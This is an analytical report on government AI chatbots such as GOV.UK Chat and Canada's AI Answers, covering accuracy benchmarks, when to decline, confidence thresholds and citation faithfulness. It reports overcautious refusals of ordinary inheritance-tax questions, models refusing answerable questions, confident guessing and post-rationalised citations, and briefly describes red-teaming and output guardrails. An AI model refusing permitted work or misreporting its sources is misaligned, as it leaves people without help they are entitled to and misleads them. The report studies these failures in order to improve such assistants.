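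No outside test of the generative version of the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot appears to have been published. According to the agency's page *CRA's online chat services*, the chatbot draws on Canada.ca pages and answers general questions, such as those about filing deadlines. Signed-in users can ask it to transfer them to a human agent, who receives a summary of the conversation. The agency tells people to use the chatbot's information at their own risk.

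### Newer assistants elsewhere

The United States launched a national assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong. Singapore was testing its own government chatbot by August, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). The agencies responsible said it would not replace helplines or staff.

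GOV.UK Chat, AI Answers and America.gov belong to central governments, not to regulators in the narrow sense, such as financial supervisors. The Canada Revenue Agency is the closest to a regulator, because it enforces the tax rules its chatbot explains. But that chatbot's results can't show how a chatbot would handle a regulator's typical questions, such as whether a firm needs a licence.

### Are general-purpose chatbots any worse?

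The main study of general-purpose chatbots on such questions comes from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a four-step method to test 11 language models on questions about British public services.

1. A language model read 2,781 GOV.UK pages and wrote about 22,000 questions with reference answers. The researchers used posts from online forums to make the questions sound natural.
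2. The models under test answered without searching the web. Seven received 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models received 500.
3. Software removed the answers in which a model had declined to help.
4. A small language model split each remaining answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer.

The score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the reference answer has six facts and a chatbot makes nine claims, six of them supported, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and the score is 0.8.

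This formula can mislead on legal questions because it counts supported claims without checking that every fact in the reference answer appears. Suppose a reference answer contains four facts, one of them a deadline. A chatbot could make four supported claims about the other three, leave out the deadline and still score 1. The formula also penalises a true and useful statement if it is missing from the reference answer.

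Without example answers to imitate, the models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Most had a median above 0.9, so their typical answer matched GOV.UK well while a minority of answers were very poor. The models declined to answer in fewer than 1.4% of cases.

The Open Data Institute gives examples of the harm the poor answers could do. One model misdescribed Guardian's Allowance, a payment to someone raising a child whose parents have died, as available only to the guardian of a child who has died. A person entitled to the money might never claim it. Another model wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a birth certificate, which could send a parent to court unnecessarily. A third, answering a pregnant woman, wrongly described a maternity grant as available in Scotland.

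The study has two further limits. A language model wrote the reference answers and people checked only a sample of 100, so some may be wrong. Newer models have also replaced many of those tested, and consumer chatbots can now search the web.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests that web search doesn't remove the problem. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated facts as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. An official assistant should have an advantage if the pages it draws on are current and state where each rule applies.

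Canadian evidence on the accuracy of public AI tools is mixed. Côté said that ChatGPT was about 56% accurate on a standard set of common Canada.ca questions, far below AI Answers. He didn't say which version was tested, whether it could search the web or how the team graded its answers. The Auditor General's staff found that public AI tools answered five out of six tax questions correctly (83%). The different questions and the Auditor General's tiny sample could explain the gap.

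The Government Digital Service also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it hasn't published those assistants' scores. A good generative assistant restricted to official pages probably beats a general chatbot that answers without searching. It's not yet clear whether it also beats the latest general chatbots with web search. When Canadian auditors put the same questions to both kinds of tool, the official one, Charlie, did worse, but it was a scripted assistant from 2020.

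### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The testers measured different things, so their results are not a reliable basis for ranking AI Answers first, GOV.UK Chat second and the others well behind.

| System | Result | What counted as a good answer | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Answers, third trial | 96.7% | Contained no error, though it might need improvement | Experts, and an automated grader for 174 answers |
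| GOV.UK Chat | 90% | Met all the standards for published GOV.UK content | Experts and automated graders |
| Public AI tools, Canadian audit | 5 of 6 | Accurate in the auditors' judgement | Federal auditors |
| Charlie | 2 of 6 | Accurate in the auditors' judgement | Federal auditors |
| Canadian tax phone staff | 17% on general individual tax questions | Accurate in the auditors' judgement | Federal auditors |
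| ChatGPT, Canadian benchmark | 56% | Not published | Not published |
| Eleven general models | Average scores of 0.75 to 0.87 | Claims matched a reference answer | Automated grader |

Changing the definition of an accurate answer could reverse the order of the top two. If Canada had counted only fully correct and useful answers, its second trial would have scored 80.5% instead of 95%. If Britain had accepted answers that were correct but incomplete, GOV.UK Chat would have scored above 90%, though nobody outside the agency can calculate how far above. The chatbot's answer to the question Which? asked about rental income was correct but incomplete, so it might pass under the Canadian rule and fail under the British one.

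The mix of questions matters as much. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 99% of questions about finding a page and 80% of questions about applying a rule. It scores about 95% overall if four-fifths of its users are looking for a page and the rest ask about a rule, but about 88% if only two-fifths are looking for a page. Signing in to an account is the most common problem people have with Canadian government websites, and the first trial ran on sign-in pages. GOV.UK Chat's users asked most often about tax, driving and benefits. Neither government reports how many questions involved applying a rule.

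Accuracy figures also usually leave out the questions a tool declines, so a tool that declines more of the hard ones can score higher. Small samples leave wide margins of error, most obviously with Charlie's six questions.

Even if the accuracy percentages were comparable, they would still count all errors equally. A critical error is a wrong or incomplete answer that could lead someone to break the law, miss a deadline or lose money or a right. Telling a woman that she can give away a rented flat without paying capital gains tax is a critical error, while leaving out a helpline's opening hours usually isn't. Under the British rule, each could count as one inaccurate answer. Two assistants could both score 95% even if one mostly omits minor details and the other gets one deadline in twenty wrong. The British and Canadian teams already have experts reading the answers, so recording how serious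 each error is would add little to their work.

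## When should an official assistant decline to answer?

An official assistant should decline to answer when its chance of being right is too low, given the harm a wrong answer would do. It rarely has to refuse outright, because it can often answer part of the question, ask for a missing fact or name the office that decides. The British and Canadian assistants do some of this, but GOV.UK Chat has also refused ordinary questions about inheritance tax.

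### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the person asking, a wrong answer costs her c, and a refusal costs her a. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth this much on average:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Declining is worth −a. Answering is therefore the better choice when

p × b − (1 − p) × c > −a

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (b + c) > c − a, so the assistant should answer only when

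p > (c − a) / (b + c)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and a refusal scores 0. The threshold for answering is then a 9/10, or 0.90, probability of being right. At exactly that probability, ten answers would on average include nine right ones that gain 9 points and one wrong one that loses 9, so answering scores the same as declining. If a refusal loses 0.5 points, the threshold falls to 8.5/10, or 0.85.

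A refusal usually inconveniences the person asking. The woman with the housing benefit letter would have to phone the agency, and she might not get through. But if the chatbot could pass her straight to an adviser who had her file, a refusal might hardly inconvenience her at all. An agency with a good phone line can therefore use a more cautious chatbot than one where nobody answers the phone.

The formula should count the user's losses. The agency lost nothing when its assistant told her 60 days instead of 30, so an agency that counted only its own losses would have little reason to make its assistant decline. After bad press, it might make the assistant decline too often, because it loses little from refusals either.

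### How the threshold moves with the question

The table applies the formula to the four levels of question described earlier. At every level, a right answer scores 1 and a refusal scores −0.5. The scores for wrong answers are invented, and an agency would have to estimate its own.

| Level of question | Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding a form or page | 1 | 0.25 |
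| 2. Stating a general rule | 4 | 0.70 |
| 3. Applying a rule to the user's facts | 9 | 0.85 |
| 4. Deciding a case | 49 | 0.97 |

At the first level, a link that is probably wrong can be worth showing, because the user will soon notice the mistake. At the fourth level, the formula doesn't really apply, because there is no right answer for the assistant to find until an official with discretion has decided. The assistant should leave that decision to the official, however confident it is.

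How confident an assistant should be before answering depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, compared with how much better a right one is. High stakes alone don't justify a refusal, because this threshold stays the same if a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal all matter ten times as much. If a woman asks for the general rule on appeal deadlines, her own deadline is probably printed on her letter. A right answer saves her a few minutes of reading, while a wrong one may stop her from reading the letter at all and make her miss her chance to appeal. If a wrong answer does 30 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is about 0.95, even though she asked only for a general rule. Agencies should probably treat deadlines as high-risk at every level.

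### Six reasons to hold back

A low chance of being right can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Example | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| No source | A shop owner asks about refusing cash, and the search finds no page on it | Say that the search found nothing, and name an office to ask |
| Ambiguous question | "I am having problems signing into my account" | Ask which account |
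| Missing personal facts | A permanent resident asks about eight months abroad | Ask whether she plans to apply for citizenship, or give the rule for both cases |
| Unsettled or recently changed law | A salesman asks whether he can deduct his MBA | Give the settled part, say what is disputed or new, and suggest an adviser |
| Another authority's matter | Someone asks a federal assistant about a driving licence | Name the right authority and link to it |
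| Request for a decision | Someone asks whether the office will accept a late appeal | Explain how to apply, then hand over to the appeals office |

The first response avoids the mistake New York's chatbot made when it told shop owners that there were "no regulations" on accepting cash.

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change the answer. Each question adds a step for the user, and Kowalczyk lists personalising answers without adding steps among the problems British designers are still working on. If only one fact matters, the assistant can often skip the question and cover both possibilities in two sentences.

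Software cannot easily detect a recent change in the law, because an outdated page looks as reliable as it did before the change. Staff know when a new rule takes effect, so they can write a notice for the assistant to show on that day, or switch off answers on the topic until the pages are correct.

When the assistant refers someone to an office, it should give the office's name, a way to reach it and a reminder of any deadline that may be running. Staff can write this text in advance, which avoids the risk of a language model getting a phone number wrong. The Department for Business and Trade's *AI Chatbot*, the official record of a British assistant for businesses, describes a similar use of predefined replies for irrelevant questions.

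### How GOV.UK Chat declines

GOV.UK Chat can decline before or after it writes an answer. A step that the Government Digital Service calls question routing sorts incoming questions and picks a response from a fixed set, so a request for advice gets a different reply from a request for information. The Service wanted the router to offer users "a constructive way forward" even when the tool can't do what they ask.

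If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the tool gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant guidance. This helps only if the user can tell what is missing. Emma's answer about eight months abroad was in effect partial but looked complete. Adding a sentence to say that citizenship applicants have a separate rule would have fixed it.

According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of the tool's technical documentation, a model checks GOV.UK Chat's finished draft against a numbered list of rules and returns the number of any rule the draft breaks. The rules cover subjects such as personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. Their exact wording is in a private file, so outsiders can't see how the rules separate information from advice.

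*Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of its original design decision, explains that the team added the check because testers had provoked answers it didn't think it could prevent by changing the model's instructions. The team considered a separate check for each rule, which would have been more transparent, but chose a single check for all the rules because it was faster and cheaper. The team also foresaw that blocking harmless answers would make the tool less useful.

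These safeguards have had some success. In the two public pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat into an inappropriate response, and the Government Digital Service reports that all of them failed. But recognising an attempt to misuse the tool is probably easier than telling a request for tax advice from a request for tax rules.

The British government also declines to offer translation. Which? reports that the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. Canada's AI Answers does respond in other languages. It was less accurate in languages other than English and French at first, so the team changed how the tool handled translation and search. In the second trial, the team scored 94 answers in 22 of these languages, and the Canada.ca Experience Office found that the scores were distributed much like those for English and French. Ninety-four answers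 is a small sample for 22 languages, but the result suggests that a government can avoid a blanket refusal by testing and improving its translations.

### The inheritance tax refusals

Ruby Flanagan, a writer for Which?, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. It replied "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". On her third attempt, it said that the response didn't meet its content guidelines, because it might be "unclear or misleading" or might offer professional advice, and suggested rephrasing. She then reworded her question to ask how she could lower her estate's taxable value, and the tool still didn't answer.

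The first refusals probably came from the question router, which seems to have treated her question as a request for advice. The third message suggests that the tool wrote an answer and the output check then blocked it. Because the message gave several possible reasons, she couldn't know which one applied or what to change.

The tool had a good reason not to recommend anything. Someone who gives away a rented flat to reduce inheritance tax may face capital gains tax on the gift, and GOV.UK Chat got this point wrong when LITRG tested it. But GOV.UK has pages on inheritance tax allowances and tax-free gifts, and explaining them only requires stating general rules. A better response would have linked to those pages, warned that a gift can lead to other taxes, and said that the tool couldn't recommend what to do with a particular estate.

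The chatbot might have answered "Which gifts are free of inheritance tax?" But a person has to know that gifts matter before she can ask that, and someone who knows it needs less help. People who don't know it will give up or ask a general chatbot that will answer them. The British government does not appear to have published anything on what people do after a refusal, although that largely determines how much the refusal harms them.

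### How AI Answers declines

AI Answers has a three-question limit partly to prevent answers that aren't grounded in government pages. The Government of Canada's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) explains that in longer conversations the system relied more on what the model had learned in training than on those pages. Long questions had the same effect, so the team limited their length too. The team found the problem partly by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

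GOV.UK Chat relies on users to keep conversations short. It uses earlier messages to interpret new ones, and *About GOV.UK Chat* tells people that answers will be more accurate if they clear their chats before asking about something new. The Canadian limit of three questions protects people who would never read that advice, but replying to a clarifying question can use up one of the three. In a demonstration recorded by the Canada School of Public Service, a user reported a problem signing in, AI Answers asked for details, and the user's reply, "CRA" (the tax agency), appears to have counted as the second question.

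In the same demonstration, AI Answers declined in a different way when asked how old someone must be to get a driving licence. It told the user to check their provincial or territorial government's website. That was right, because the federal government doesn't issue driving licences, but the answer didn't include a link. The assistant could have asked which of Canada's 13 provinces and territories the user lived in, then linked to the right page.

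When asked whether Santa Claus is real, a Government of Canada chatbot replied that an answer "was not found on Government of Canada websites". This wording is accurate because it describes a failed search without claiming that no answer exists. A harder test would be a question about a federal benefit that the websites cover but the search misses. The user would get the same message and might conclude that the benefit does not exist.

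According to *ai answers*, the code page for AI Answers, the chatbot sends users to an official step-by-step questionnaire where one exists instead of duplicating it, because chatbots aren't good at working through a fixed series of questions. This suits questions about eligibility, where one missed step can change the result.

### Why language models guess

Telling a model to say when it doesn't know an answer doesn't always work. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

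"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' confident false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from a huge amount of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model answering from memory may also get an obscure rule for a small benefit wrong.

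In the second stage, developers adjust the model and measure it on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and about 76 if it guesses, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

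They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, as in the first worked example above. The model that guesses now gets 76 points for its right answers and loses 216 for its 24 wrong ones, for a total of −140. The model that declines to answer when its confidence is low still scores 70.

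Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search fails. The US officials who tried to make their tool say "I don't know" less often were grading it in much the same way.

### How to estimate the chance of being right

The decision rule needs a value for p, which an assistant cannot measure directly. Developers can estimate it by combining several kinds of evidence.

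One reason to decline is that the retrieved text isn't enough to answer the question. A search by meaning returns the closest passages it can find, even if none of them contains the answer. Before the assistant writes anything, a separate check can list the facts an answer needs and look for each one in the passages. For a question about keeping workers' tips, it would look for a rule on who may keep them. New York's page on reporting tips had no such rule, so this check would probably have stopped the false answer. DSIT says GOV.UK Chat assesses whether it can probably answer a question before it generates a reply, but doesn't explain how.

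A developer can also check for agreement by having the model answer the same question several times and comparing the results. If it gives three different birthdays for the same person, that is a clear sign of guessing. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can also come from a common misconception that the model reproduces. New York's chatbot wrongly told all ten Markup staff members who asked that landlords could refuse housing vouchers. A check for agreement would have rated that answer as very safe. It would give the same rating to an answer based on an outdated page, which the model would repeat accurately every time.

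The developer can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, or calculate a confidence score from its output. The score is calibrated if answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Many scores aren't calibrated, so an agency has to test them on its own questions.

1. Subject-matter experts grade the assistant's answers to a large set of real questions.
2. The team sorts the answers into groups by confidence score and works out how many in each group were right.
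3. It sets the cut-off at the lowest score where the answers are right often enough, with a higher cut-off for costly mistakes such as deadlines.
4. It tests the cut-off on new questions, and repeats the work when the model or the source pages change.

If answers with a score of 0.9 were right only 75% of the time, a cut-off of 0.9 would let through far too many errors. The team would have to raise the cut-off or make the score more accurate.

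### What recent tests found

Models given no confidence threshold can answer much too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, on 1,000 questions where it could choose to decline. It tended to decline only when its confidence fell below about 39%. If declining does no harm, this fits the decision rule only when a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When the researchers gave the model a threshold, it followed it imperfectly. A rise of one percentage point in its confidence offset only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold, which made it somewhat too cautious.

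*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for instance because they rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. One question asked how much medicine to give a dog, and included the prescription in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. That is very like asking an official assistant for an appeal deadline without saying which decision the letter contains.

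The models' results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct refusals on a medical set. Larger models were hardly any better. Training models to reason step by step, which makes them better at mathematics, reduced correct refusals by 24% on average. Some models' reasoning included doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could detect internally that a problem had no solution but still fail to indicate this in their answers.

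Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction describing when to hold back led to more correct refusals without many more unnecessary ones. However, the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the language model that graded the answers matched human judgement in only 88% of the cases checked.

In another test, instructions did produce unnecessary refusals. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tried three older OpenAI models on 50 items, too few for precise rates. When instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have declined, but refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5, the model behind New York's original chatbot, still answered 6% of the time when it should have declined, and had particular trouble with conflicting evidence.

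Newer models still differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this is the share it answers wrongly, rather than answering in part or declining. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

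Suppose two models each get 60 out of 100 questions right. Of the other 40, the first answers 51% wrongly, or about 20, and the second answers 4% wrongly, or one or two. Artificial Analysis's overall score appears to count a wrong answer as heavily as a right one and doesn't penalise refusals, so a model gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A sensible threshold for a question about an appeal deadline would be much higher. But this scoring is better than that of most tests, which, as Artificial Analysis (2025) complained, push models to attempt every question.

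The test behind these rates measures what a model can recall from memory, while an assistant like GOV.UK Chat is given relevant text and told to use nothing else, so the rates do not describe how such an assistant performs. It typically errs by misreading a page or relying on the wrong one, and a model that rarely guesses from memory could still do either. The rates may partly indicate what a model will do when the search finds nothing useful, but an agency can learn more by testing its own assistant with the relevant page removed.

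### How many questions should go unanswered?

A higher confidence threshold prevents errors but also withholds right answers. Suppose people ask an assistant 1,000 questions within its remit, and the team can sort them by confidence. The assistant would correctly answer 99% of the safest 600, 92% of the next 200, 80% of the next 100 and 50% of the last 100. The two right-hand columns show the total value to users, counting a right answer as 1 and a refusal as −0.5.

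| Policy | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Value if an error costs 9 | Value if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 92 | 90.8% | 80 | 816 |
| Decline the least certain 100 | 90% | 42 | 95.3% | 430 | 766 |
| Decline the least certain 200 | 80% | 22 | 97.3% | 480 | 656 |
| Answer only the safest 600 | 60% | 6 | 99.0% | 340 | 388 |

When the penalty for an error is 9, the assistant should decline the 200 questions it is least certain about. This matches the earlier threshold of 0.85, because the assistant answers the groups with accuracies of 99% and 92% and declines the other two. When the penalty is only 1, as when someone is looking for a form, it should answer every question. A single cut-off for the whole service would therefore be too strict for some questions and too loose for others.

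The most cautious policy has the highest accuracy but isn't the best in either column. Reducing the number of answers from 800 to 600 avoids 16 more errors but also withholds 184 correct answers, so a government should publish its answer rate alongside its accuracy.

The two figures together don't show whether an assistant declines the right questions. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its remit. A confident answer to the other 12% might have been dangerous, or those questions might be more like the inheritance tax question. To find out, the Government Digital Service could have experts read a sample of the declined questions and count how many the guidance on GOV.UK would have answered.

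## How should an answer cite the official source?

An official assistant should link each important claim to the passage that supports it. For a deadline or an amount of money, it should also quote the sentence that sets the rule. The British and Canadian assistants both provide links, but neither links each claim to its source. Tests of other systems have found that links often open a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. Even a link that does support the claim usually leads only to the agency's explanation of the law, which may leave out an exception.

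### What can be wrong with a link

Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the housing benefit letter that she has 30 days to appeal, and adds a link. The link may not open, because the language model made up the address. It may open a page that doesn't mention the 30-day limit. Or it may open a page that gives the limit, although the model never used that page and wrote "30 days" from what it had learned in training.

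A reader would notice a dead link at once, but would have to read the page to find out that it didn't support the answer. If the page did support the answer but the model hadn't used it, the reader couldn't tell. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also influenced what the model wrote. They contrast this with post-rationalisation, where the model already has an answer and attaches a source that seems to match. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page that confirms it, or one about Berlin's nightlife.

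If a model cites a page it didn't use, the page may support its answer now but contradict it later. Suppose the limit falls from 30 days to 21 and staff correct the page. A model that relies on the page will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep giving 30 days and linking to the corrected page.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers often use two measures of how well citations support an answer's claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. The table shows both measures for an invented answer with four sentences and five links.

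| Sentence in the answer | Linked pages | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can appeal if you think the decision is wrong. | Appeals guide; benefit overview | Both do |
| You have 60 days from the date of the letter. | Appeals page for another benefit | No |
| Send the form to the appeals office. | Appeals guide; agency home page | Only the guide does |
| Your payments will continue during the appeal. | None | No |

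Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five links support their sentence, so precision is 60%.

A team could improve these figures without improving the answer. Removing the link from the sentence about the deadline would raise precision to 3/4, or 75%, but the deadline would still be wrong, and the user would lose the link that could have shown her it came from the page for another benefit. Adding "Housing benefit helps people pay their rent", with a link to a page that supports it, would raise both figures without telling her anything useful. In a real example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asked how long a character in a novel was in a coma, and the model attached five citations to the word "novel" and the book's title but none to the answer, "three months". An agency should therefore calculate recall separately for deadlines, amounts and conditions.

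*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) applied both measures to early AI search engines. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. Recall fell to about 44% on open-ended essay questions, which web pages generally don't answer directly. The search engines tested are now old, but people also ask official assistants questions that no single page answers.

### How often citations fail

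Invented web addresses are the easiest problem to fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten AI systems and found that 5% to 18% didn't work, depending on the system. They then searched an archive of old web pages for the dead links. Between 3% and 13% of all the links had no archived copy and had probably never existed.

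The researchers also gave three models a tool for checking links while writing an answer. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also finished below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Developers of an official assistant can avoid relying on the model for addresses by numbering the retrieved pages, having the model give only a number, and letting ordinary software insert the address. This prevents invented addresses, though the model could still pick the wrong page.

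Citing a page that doesn't support the claim is a much bigger problem than citing a broken link. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the open web and used a language model to check each claim against the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

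The cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims as the models searched more. For GPT-5.4, the share was 79% when it could make only two searches or other tool calls, 46% with ten calls, and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell more slowly, from 80% to 58%. An official assistant that searches one government's website for one short answer is closer to the two-call condition, where about a fifth of claims still lacked support.

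The true figures may be somewhat better, because if a paragraph had one link at the end, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, possibly including some it wasn't meant to cover. An unsupported claim may still be true. But a person checking a deadline, like the grader, can't tell which sentences the link is meant to support.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) is the best-known study of legal tools. The Stanford-led team registered 202 legal questions in advance, put them to three commercial research tools for US lawyers, and graded the answers by hand. They graded a response as accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority, incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims, and hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims.

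| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The links led to real documents, but Lexis+ AI described a California ruling on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. In another answer, it described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck that law down. Both citations would pass if someone checked only that the cases existed.

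Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any case marked as overruled. If so, a sensible precaution against citing bad law left the claims that most needed checking without citations. An official assistant could make the same mistake if it answered from an outdated page and then hid the link for that reason, so it should remove the claim along with the link.

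These tools date from spring 2024, and about a third of the questions concerned differences between courts or changes in the law. Government guidance is usually easier to read than court judgments, so an official assistant should do better. But most people who use official assistants lack a lawyer's training to spot a bad citation.

A chatbot can cite the wrong provision even when it has been given the right one. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), citation accuracy peaked at 70.3% even when the model was given the correct provision. The scoring was lenient because it checked only the article number, while 69% of the reference provisions specified a subdivision, which a person looking for an exception often needs.

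There is less evidence on whether models use the pages they cite. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this in three steps.

1. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. For example, it wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger.
2. The researchers copied four words from that sentence into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, such as the plot of a Batman cartoon.
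3. They asked the question again, leaving the article about Ledger in place. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues reported a rate of up to 57% with a different model, but Khan and Bhuyan found that the earlier method lacked a necessary control, so that figure may be too high. Khan and Bhuyan used small models, and official assistants use much larger ones.

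Even so, the result is a concern for government websites, where pages about different benefits use almost the same words. If matching words can lead a chatbot to cite a page, shared words such as "appeal", "letter" and "days" could lead it to cite the page for the wrong benefit.

### A list of pages or a single link

GOV.UK Chat lists the pages it used under each answer. AI Answers gives one link, under the words "Check your answer and take the next step".

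The British list began as a tool for the developers, who wanted to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. When testing began, they found that users valued it too. The Government Digital Service says it keeps the list mainly so that users can check an answer before acting on it and go on to a form or a fuller explanation.

The Canadian team tried not to give people too many citations to choose from. In the Canada School of Public Service recording, Gil Côté said that a list of citations often confuses people about "which one should they trust?" The assistant's answers are also meant to be no longer than four sentences. That should make them easier to check, since each extra claim could be wrong. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's answers were the longest and contained the most hallucinations.

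A page that helps someone take the next step may not support the answer. One user in the Canadian trials received tax refunds by direct deposit but still got old-age pension payments by cheque. AI Answers explained that the two programmes don't share bank details automatically, told the user to sign up separately, and added that the change might take one or two payment cycles. It linked to a page about direct deposit for government payments, which was probably what the user needed most. But if the page didn't mention payment cycles, the user couldn't check that claim.

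Links to general topic pages were the most common reason answers were marked "needs improvement" in the third trial, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office. A topic page is a poor source because the user has to search again to find the rule or the form.

GOV.UK Chat lists its links below the whole answer, so a user who wants to check a deadline may have to open several pages to find it. The experiments described earlier suggest that many people won't open any of them.

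The Government of Canada's *Reference checklist for AI help applications* tells departments to make citation links highly visible but doesn't specify how many to include. The best design would probably link each claim that someone might act on separately to the right heading on the source page, and add a button for the form or service. A four-sentence answer might then have two source links and a button, which seems unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

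### The invented French addresses

In early tests of AI Answers, the model was more likely to invent web addresses for French pages than for English ones. Most Canadian government pages have an address in their own language, so "revenue-agency" and "payments" in an English address might be "agence-revenu" and "paiements" in the French one. The Government of Canada found that the model often changed the language code but left the rest in English. At other times it translated the address, often wrongly.

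The team changed the process for French questions.

1. The system translates the question into English but supplies the search results and web addresses in French.
2. The model writes its answer in English.
3. The system translates the answer into French and shows it with a link to a French government page.

By the second trial, French answers and citations scored almost as well as English ones. Supplying the real addresses presumably fixed most of the broken links, and writing in English first improved the answers. *Evaluating and mitigating LLM performance disparities on French and English text generation* found a similar accuracy gap between the two languages on 104 pairs of questions about Canadian safety and regulation. It also found that machine translation could help, but warned that translation may not always be acceptable.

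A French speaker who checks a translated answer is comparing it with a page originally written or approved in French. If the two use different words for a legal term, she may wonder whether they mean the same thing. Quoting the rule directly from the French page would avoid this.

### Preparing the pages

A good citation depends on work staff do before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK Chat's filters use information stored with each page to favour authoritative, current sources. DSIT reports that the publishing system also sends a new copy of a page to the chatbot's search index whenever staff publish or change it. Neither this indexing nor the live downloading in AI Answers helps if staff have not updated the page itself.

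Splitting a page into passages can separate a rule from the words that show what it applies to. For example, a passage might contain only "You have 60 days from the date on your letter." Without the heading "Appeals about disability payments", it looks like a good answer to the woman's question about housing benefit. GOV.UK Chat therefore keeps the headings above each passage and gives them to the language model along with a description of the page. The same headings could appear beside the link so the user can also see which benefit the rule is for.

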